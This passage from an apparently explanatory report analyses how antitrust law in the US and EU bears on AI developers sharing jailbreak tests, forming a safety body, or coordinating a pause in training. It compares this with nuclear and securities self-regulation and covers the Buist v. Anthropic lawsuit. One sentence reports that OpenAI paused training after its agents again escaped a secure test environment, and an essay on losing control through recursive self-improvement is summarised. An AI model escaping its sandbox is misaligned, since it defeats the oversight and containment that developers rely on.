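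The Justice Department has issued these letters for similar projects. In 2000 it said it wouldn't challenge a plan by energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats, and in 2014 it approved a similar plan from the security company CyberPoint. The department can also work fast. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within a week of receiving the necessary information, and in April 2020 the department cleared a group of medical distributors in less than a week. A similar promise for AI safety would remove much of the delay without a new law.

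The FTC route is less useful when time is short. The commissioners usually give an opinion only on a substantial or novel legal question or a matter of significant public interest. A joint AI safety body would probably meet that test. But neither agency will approve a vague idea, so SAFA's founders would first have to settle its membership, powers and rules on data. A letter about SAFA as a body that only writes standards wouldn't cover it if SAFA later began telling members when to release their models.

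The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection, because it binds courts and applies to claims under similar state laws. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement limit their liability for the activity they describe to actual damages, plus interest and costs. The agencies publish the participants' names and a general description of the work. A defendant that wins can recover its legal fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or in bad faith.

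Joint ventures under the act may test products and exchange research information. Felstead thinks this would cover developers that jointly design ways to attack their own models or share technical benchmarks. The act doesn't protect exchanges about prices, costs, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably needs them, so it would be much more likely to protect sharing a jailbreak test than sharing a release date. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI performance and safety, has filed notices under the act since 2020.

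To qualify as a standards body, SAFA would need procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It would have trouble showing a balance of interests if three companies made every decision. The act also covers using a standard to check whether a product complies, which should help if SAFA tests models itself. It less clearly covers SAFA's work certifying auditors.

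The protection for standards bodies covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. After *Hydrolevel*, ASME would have had good reason to want this protection, but it would not have helped McDonnell & Miller. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need to file as a joint venture to limit their own damages, and their agreement would have to stay within the research, testing and other activities that the act allows.

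### The agencies' missing guidelines

For 24 years, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. Under them, the agencies would apply the rule of reason even to a normally illegal type of agreement, if the agreement was reasonably necessary for a joint project that made the companies more efficient. A lawyer could have used that test to defend a narrow confidentiality rule inside a joint testing programme.

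The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the law firm Cadwalader, they said the text no longer reflected court decisions since 2000 and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* notes that the agencies told companies to review the statutes and case law themselves.

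On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. Ferguson said in the Justice Department's announcement that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies asked which topics and technologies needed guidance and gave data sharing and algorithmic pricing as examples, but did not mention AI safety. They do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December.

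One important response came from the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia, who can bring their own cases whatever the federal agencies decide. The law firm Wiley Rein summarises their comment in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). The attorneys general accept that cooperation can help competition but oppose special exceptions for particular industries. They say an exchange of data shouldn't get automatic protection just because the figures are old or combined, or pass through an intermediary. These features would count in a company's favour, but a court would still have to examine the market and the effects of the exchange.

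California and New York both signed, so a federal safe harbour for AI safety might not reassure a cautious lawyer in California. The states' approach could catch a harmful scheme that a fixed list of conditions would allow, but it would also leave companies with the uncertainty that the inquiry was supposed to reduce.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of antitrust experts on whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and several suggested business review letters or advisory opinions. One thought a standards body could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

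The experts also disagreed about what guidance could achieve. One objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because a Supreme Court decision arguably rules that out and because agencies could end up weighing many other social and economic goals too. On that view, guidance can explain how to share a jailbreak lawfully but can't make an anticompetitive agreement legal on safety grounds. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists argue than of how many support each side.

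### How European law differs

Article 101 of the EU treaty applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe, even if American companies make them in California. It has two stages. The first asks whether an agreement has the aim or effect of restricting competition. If so, the companies can still defend it at the second stage, under Article 101(3), by proving four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
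- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- Enough competition remains in the market.

Companies can raise this defence for any agreement, though it rarely succeeds for price fixing or similar conduct. The American per se rule allows no such defence. European law is also generally more open to arguments about technical progress, and the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept some benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if consumers in the affected market share in them. A developer could try to extend that reasoning to safer AI. It would have to show that its own customers benefited enough to make up for the harm the agreement did them, which may be difficult when most of the people unsafe AI could harm have never bought the product.

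The European rules on data are stricter in one respect. A company that receives a rival's confidential plans can be liable after a single meeting, even if it shares nothing in return, because courts presume that it will use what it heard unless it objects or reports the disclosure. An OpenAI engineer who heard Google's release date at a SAFA meeting would therefore need to object at once, and should have the objection recorded in the minutes.

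European guidance on standards is more specific than anything now in force in the United States. A standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free not to follow it and everyone can access it on fair terms. SAFA would have trouble meeting the first condition if only its founders could vote, and the third if it punished members for departing from a standard. If a body failed these conditions, the Commission would examine its effects rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Under the guidelines, companies should also remain free to go further than environmental and similar standards require.

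The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the three founders could well exceed. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but its guidance doesn't bind national courts. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

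## Whether competitors may agree to slow AI development

Developers that share details of a jailbreak or adopt a testing standard can still decide for themselves when to release their next model. In a coordinated slowdown they give up part of that freedom, which makes it the hardest kind of safety cooperation to defend under antitrust law. It is, in form, an output restriction, like three oil companies agreeing to pump 10% less, which makes drivers pay more for fuel. Similarly, if three AI companies agree not to train larger models until March, their customers pay the same subscription for an older model. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

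### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

In the first half of 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. The institute wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already speeding up AI development. It said that rare faults in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as each generation built the next, until people lost control. It also acknowledged that progress might level off on its own.

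Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did too. It saw little use in pausing alone, because that "would change who the front-runner is" and not much else. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

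Next, in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This was legally the safest of the year's calls because the signatories were asking a government to act.

Amodei's essay of 12 September called for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on the rate of progress, and the heads of other AI companies replied publicly. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes the replies as a lawsuit later presented them. Within about an hour Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body.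 Two days later Altman said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". As Levine reports them, none of these statements specifies a date, a limit on training or a model that a company would hold back.

### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Somebody tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
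2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers receive a notice and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step causes most of the legal trouble. Suppose Company A's model fails a test on biological weapons. If only A stops, it has made a decision about its own product. If B and C also stop, their customers lose products that may not have failed any test. Stopping may be sensible, since similar models often have similar capabilities, but B and C would be limiting their output because of a promise to a competitor.

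Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a company to stop. Felstead assesses each under Section 1:

| Version | What obliges a company to pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Contract among developers | A promise to the other developers | Considerable risk that a court applies the per se rule |
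| Shared auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still similar to an output restriction |
| Law | A statute or regulation | No violation |

Developers that sign separate contracts with an auditor may still be found to have agreed with one another. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Several agreed on condition that their rivals did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2000. AI developers that each promised an auditor to stop whenever a rival's model failed would have a similar problem if each signed only because the others were signing.

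If the auditor ran objective tests and had no discretion over the result, it would also prevent a developer from using the scheme to delay a rival at a convenient moment. Felstead thinks this could help the companies argue for the rule of reason. He leaves open whether such an auditor could also count as a standards body, which would bring it under the 1993 act on joint research and standards.

OpenAI's charter raises the same question. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says that OpenAI would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement might violate Section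 1, though the charter's conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

A company that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too, so the participants want a firm commitment, prompt notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also prove that the competitors have an agreement and what its terms are.

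A contract with fines large enough to deter cheating would reassure members, but a plaintiff could use it to show that the companies had bound themselves to limit their output. The inspectors' reports would show when each company had stopped development and for how long, which would help the plaintiff calculate damages.

The companies could lower the legal risk by dropping their commitments to one another. Each could publish its own rule about when it will stop training, let outside testers publish their results, and change the rule whenever it liked. But the leading company could then abandon its rule just when the rule began to hurt its business, and its rivals would know that when they wrote theirs.

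### When courts accept limits among competitors

In a case about a pause in AI development, a court would probably rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions, both written by Justice John Paul Stevens. The one more helpful to AI companies is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many college football games could appear on television and how often any one team could be shown. Two universities sued because they wanted to sell the television rights to more of their games.

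The Court said that competitors who limit output normally face the per se rule. It made an exception for the NCAA because football teams can't produce a game without agreeing on rules, such as the size of the field, the number of players and how much violence to allow. The Court thought judges should hear the competitors' reasons in an industry where the product requires such cooperation.

The NCAA lost anyway. The Court accepted that teams needed common rules to play football, but not that they needed to restrict television coverage. The restrictions raised prices and reduced the number of games viewers could see. A defendant therefore needs more than review under the rule of reason to win.

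AI companies would have trouble showing that a joint limit on training is necessary for their product to exist, because each of them already builds and sells models without one. They could argue that the real product is *safe* frontier AI, which no company can afford to supply while its rivals race. A judge might answer that almost any cartel could describe its product in a way that made the cartel necessary.

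Felstead's 2025 paper also argues that *NCAA* leaves room for the rule of reason where judges lack experience with a type of arrangement. The Court expressly said that its decision did not rest on that ground, but in other cases it has been reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar agreements. That reluctance could help AI developers who agree to slow down, since courts have seen many agreements to produce less but very few to research more slowly. The government accused American carmakers of a similar agreement over smog equipment, but the companies settled before a court could rule on the claims.

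A short pause inside a genuine joint project would have a better chance of being lawful. Felstead cites an opinion in which Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason normally applies when companies become more productive by combining their efforts. If three developers shared a test environment and agreed to stop using it until they had repaired a fault, the pause would be a small part of a useful project. An agreement to halt all advanced training would be hard to present as a minor part of a joint project.

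The second decision is much less helpful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association's code of ethics barred engineers from quoting a price until a client had chosen one of them. The association argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. This fear had some basis, since bridges and buildings can collapse.

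The Court refused to consider whether the association was right about the danger. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and judges could not reopen that decision for one industry. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm when badly made, so exempting dangerous products would leave little of the law in place.

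The case for a pause starts from a very similar claim, that competition makes AI companies careless. The companies could still compete on price and service during a pause. But they would have to justify it by arguing that they were competing too hard to build better models, and the engineers lost their case with that kind of argument.

### Would a catastrophic risk change the result?

Felstead suggests the answer may be different because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic, widespread and fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the companies. He thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that began only when a model failed a test.

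An agreement to slow development is difficult to defend because of how courts count harms and benefits. Suppose a six-month pause costs customers $20 billion in delayed improvements but lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The lower risk is worth $50 billion, so society gains $30 billion overall. But if only a fifth of the damage would fall on the companies' customers, their share of the benefit is $10 billion, and a court that looked only at the market for AI services would find a net loss of $10 billion.

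Bad engineering could also harm outsiders when the Court decided *Professional Engineers* in 1978, since most people who cross a badly designed bridge never hired the engineer. AI differs in the scale of the possible harm, because no engineering failure could do $10 trillion of damage. It is also less regulated. The engineers' clients could turn to state licensing boards and building codes, while most of the rules for frontier AI are still voluntary. A judge might find these differences important, but the Court's reasoning was about who should make exceptions to the law, and the Court left that to Congress.

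The best lower-court precedent for a more generous approach is *United States v. Brown University* (1993). Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them, which they said left more money for students who needed it. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have given more weight to such social benefits, partly because they could widen students' choices. The case settled before the trial court reconsidered it. But the universities were non-profits giving out charity, so AI companies would have to persuade a judge that the reasoning extends to for-profit companies.

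Companies could also make an argument about the market itself, that safety benefits their own customers. If a disaster led governments to ban advanced models, customers would lose access to them, so a short delay now might mean more AI services over ten years. The companies would need evidence of how likely the disaster was and how much a pause would reduce the risk, and their own experts disagree about both. The plaintiff could reply that the companies should have asked the government for a rule, which would have protected customers without a private agreement.

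If a court struck down an agreement to pause AI development, each company could still decide on its own to hold back a dangerous model for as long as it liked. Judges may therefore feel less pressure to find an exception to antitrust law than the size of the danger suggests.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court may consider some of these arguments in *Buist v. Anthropic*, the class action filed on 18 September. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their only claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1.

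The plaintiffs say the companies agreed publicly, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. The complaint quotes Amodei's line that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It also cites a July statement, probably the employees' letter, in which executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs add that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

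The plaintiffs rely on Amodei's request for a waiver and on Altman's answer that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan reports that they treat Altman's answer as proof of intent. But Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which could mean outside inspections and common tests, so the companies can offer an innocent reading.

The plaintiffs object to the companies making an agreement without regulation or an exemption from Congress, but not to their asking Congress for either, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

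The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because subscription prices have not risen. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so a customer who gets slower improvements at the same price has paid too much. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, the overcharge for 10 million subscribers would be $240 million a year, or $720 million in tripled damages.

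To collect damages, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They sued six days after the essay, when the alleged agreement could hardly have changed any product. Levine reports that they concede this problem in their complaint but argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest. The problem is smaller for their injunction request, because a plaintiff can get an injunction by showing a threatened loss, while damages require a loss that has already happened.

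The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four with the complaint, and none had answered it in court. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. As of early December, the press does not appear to have reported any answer or ruling, and the court does not appear to have certified a class.

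### When public statements amount to an agreement

The developers' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to do anything. They would rely on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about regional telephone companies. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but the telephone companies mostly stayed out of one another's territories. Two customers sued, arguing that the companies must have agreed to do so.

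The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the customers hadn't given enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Competitors can behave alike because each sees the same market and reaches the same conclusion. The customers had quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a rival's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The majority noted that he had called the idea bad business in the same article. Stevens, who dissented, thought the first remark helped the customers' case.

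If all four AI companies slowed down next year, that alone would not prove they had agreed to do so. Each might have seen the same alarming result in testing or run short of computing power. Each might also have read statements by the other companies' executives and guessed that it could safely wait. Antitrust law allows a company to consider what it expects its rivals to do, as long as it makes no agreement with them.

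Besides similar behaviour by the companies, the *Buist* plaintiffs can cite what was said, by whom and on what day, as well as a working group in which the companies met. Courts also look for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. Anthropic had said that stopping alone would achieve little, and the plaintiffs can argue that a slowdown is rational only if rivals join it.

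But it is unclear what the companies promised. "Dario is right" is an opinion about a proposal and doesn't commit Musk's company to delay a model. Altman did make a commitment, but Amodei's first step was to let outside evaluators into the company, which doesn't limit output. The working group may have been discussing a standards body. To win, the plaintiffs would need evidence connecting these talks to a joint decision about the pace of development.

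Whether a suit survives early dismissal depends heavily on the facts alleged in the complaint, as two other recent cases show. A federal judge in New Mexico let most of a suit proceed against oil companies accused of conspiring to slow shale production, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. A New York judge permanently dismissed price-fixing claims against three makers of concrete additives because the buyers had not adequately alleged a conspiracy, according to Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good*. If the AI companies win a dismissal at that stage, they avoid most of the cost of defending the case; otherwise, the plaintiffs can demand emails and minutes from the working group.

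A chief executive who invites rivals to slow AI development takes a legal risk even if nobody accepts, because the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act without proving an agreement. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks the company had made on a public call with financial analysts. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that statute, so *Buist* still depends on proof of an agreement.

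### Lawful ways to slow down

Any developer can pause on its own. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Other developers could respond to that news by checking their own systems or stopping training too. They would take on more legal risk if they first asked OpenAI how long it planned to pause.

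A legal duty to pause would solve the problem for all of them, but approval from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The White House reportedly told SAFA's founders to agree on standards among themselves, but under this ruling they have little reason to expect that to protect them.

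A state could also require or authorise a pause. Antitrust law exempts private companies that act under a clear state policy, provided that state officials actively supervise what they do. If California allowed developers to agree on a pause, its officials would need the power to review and reject the terms. A Chinese developer would be outside the scheme unless it did business in the state.

The companies can ask for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to lobby jointly, even if they hope to damage a rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore draft a bill together and campaign for it in Congress. The bill could require every frontier developer to pause at a certain level of danger.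 In *Buist*, the companies could argue that some of their September statements were part of such a campaign.

That protection doesn't cover an agreement to slow down until Congress acts. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients refused new cases to make the city raise their fees. The city gave in, and many people thought the increase was overdue. The Supreme Court still ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, because the lawyers had restricted their services to get the law they wanted. AI companies that stopped releasing models to put pressure on Congress would be in much the same position. The protection also wouldn't cover exchanging release dates at meetings about lobbying.

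The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a less familiar route. Section 708 of the act lets the government bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement for national defence and gives them a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. Its conditions are strict:

- The president, or an official acting for him, must start the process and find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
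- Federal officials oversee the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC can monitor them.
- The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
- The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.
- A company that is sued must prove that its actions fell within the agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

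In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment, medicines and other medical goods. The agreement took effect in August, five months after the president declared an emergency over COVID-19. A five-month wait would be slow for a danger that a test had just found, but the government could prepare an agreement in advance and write a plan for each danger it covered.

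The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it could plausibly cover a model capable of attacking power grids. But Congress wrote the act mainly to help the country produce more of what it needs, and the government has used these agreements for purposes such as shipping capacity and medical supplies. An agreement to hold back a product would be a new use, so a plaintiff could argue that it fell outside the act, and the companies would have no close precedent to cite in their defence.

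The government would also run such a pause, unlike one that SAFA organised. Federal officials would know who had agreed to stop and on what terms, and the attorney general could refuse an agreement that mainly protected the members' sales. The companies would need the president to start the process, and Huamani reports that the president has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

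## Self-regulation in nuclear power, securities and chemicals

Government power has backed self-regulation much more strongly in some American industries than in others. Nuclear plants answer to a strict federal regulator and to their own industry's inspectors. The law requires stockbrokers to belong to a body that can expel them. Chemical companies ran a safety programme for about 15 years before requiring outside certification.

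### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit based in Atlanta.

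The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the utilities' motive. Another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the utilities, so even a well-run utility had reason to worry about the worst-run one.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO's methods. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that inspection only and could take good ideas back to their own utilities.

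An INPO inspection took five to six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team studied maintenance, training and the plant's record of correcting its mistakes, and watched operators handle exercises in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

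The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage at their own plants, also charged less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and it risked losing its cover. No utility had ever left. Membership was therefore close to compulsory in practice, although the law did not require it.

INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

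This system took time to gain authority. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but gave it the authority to press them to change.

### What confidentiality costs, and what the regulator adds

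INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. It told government auditors that publication would make plant staff less candid and push utilities to aim for the legal minimum, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had to read the reports but could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

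GAO found that the public lost some information as a result. Over two years, the NRC dropped about 12 of its own public warnings because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 90 warnings a year, so it withheld roughly 6% of those it would otherwise have published. GAO told the NRC to publish such warnings anyway. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would also have to choose whether to publish a warning if SAFA had already sent one to its members in private.

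Peer pressure worked slowly at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In March 1987 the NRC, which Rees later called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied much of the evidence and pressure, but it had no legal power to close the plant.

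### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American plants improved greatly after INPO's founding:

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor, in person-rem (approximate) | 790 | 330 | 120 | 80 |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 66% | 88% | 91% |

The first row is the total radiation dose received by everyone who worked at an average reactor in a year. The second mainly measures reliability, but a plant that runs steadily has usually had fewer breakdowns. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

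INPO was not the only reason the nuclear industry improved. The government tightened its rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. Radiation doses also fell partly because workers finished installing equipment that the NRC had required after the accident, work that had exposed them to extra radiation in the early 1980s.

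Researchers can't easily separate these causes, because every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised both for inspecting some plants too leniently, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

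Peer inspection may also be unusually easy in the nuclear industry. Many utilities sold power in separate regions, so an engineer from one could tour another's plant without learning much that would help win customers. Michael Bromwich, then the top US offshore drilling regulator, doubted that peer inspection would work for oil companies, because inspectors might see technology that a company wanted to hide from its rivals. AI developers are closer to oil companies in this respect, since a SAFA inspector on loan from Google would learn a good deal from two weeks inside OpenAI.

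### Stockbrokers and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, is a private non-profit that oversees about 3,300 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Federal law gives FINRA powers that an ordinary trade association lacks. Almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them and can change them. FINRA can demand records from its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally can't keep doing business with the public. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules also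 require public representatives to outnumber industry ones on its board.

FINRA's members fund it, mostly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its income exceeds $1 billion a year. It imposed fines of about $54 million in 2022 and $89 million in 2023, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021 for outages and for misleading customers. That was about 3% of the company's revenue for the year. FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million in March 2025, partly for ignoring signs of misconduct.

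SEC supervision can also protect self-regulation from antitrust law. For most of its history, the New York Stock Exchange made its members charge fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price fixing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. The SEC abolished fixed commissions the same year. A supervised AI body might gain similar legal protection, but the case also shows that an industry's own rules can serve its members at their customers' expense for a long time.

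### Where securities self-regulation has failed

NASD, FINRA's predecessor, did little to stop its most powerful members from overcharging investors. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that for many large companies the dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which was their profit, at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

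FINRA was also slow to catch Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA and NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Some staff had wrongly believed the certificates were outside their authority. SAFA could make the same mistake if its rules covered released models and someone reported a danger in a model that a company used only internally.

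Many brokers break the rules more than once. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They found that:

- about 7% had a record of misconduct;
- those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again;
- about half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year.

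Some firms seemed to specialise in hiring them. Expelling a bad firm does limited good if its brokers can move to the next one.

These findings don't show that FINRA is useless, since nobody can observe how brokers would behave without it. Researchers could reach them only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which also lets customers check its work. INPO publishes nothing comparable about individual plants.

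FINRA's power to expel firms now faces a constitutional challenge. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise so much government power without supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Other brokers argue that FINRA can't fine them without a jury trial, relying on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited the SEC's own power to impose penalties.

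A purely voluntary SAFA would largely avoid this problem, because it would use no government power. But if Congress made membership compulsory, it would probably have to let a federal agency review serious penalties before they took effect. That review could delay a penalty meant to stop the release of a dangerous model.

In 2004 the SEC also tried voluntary supervision, letting large investment banks join a programme that relied heavily on the banks' own risk assessments. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight.

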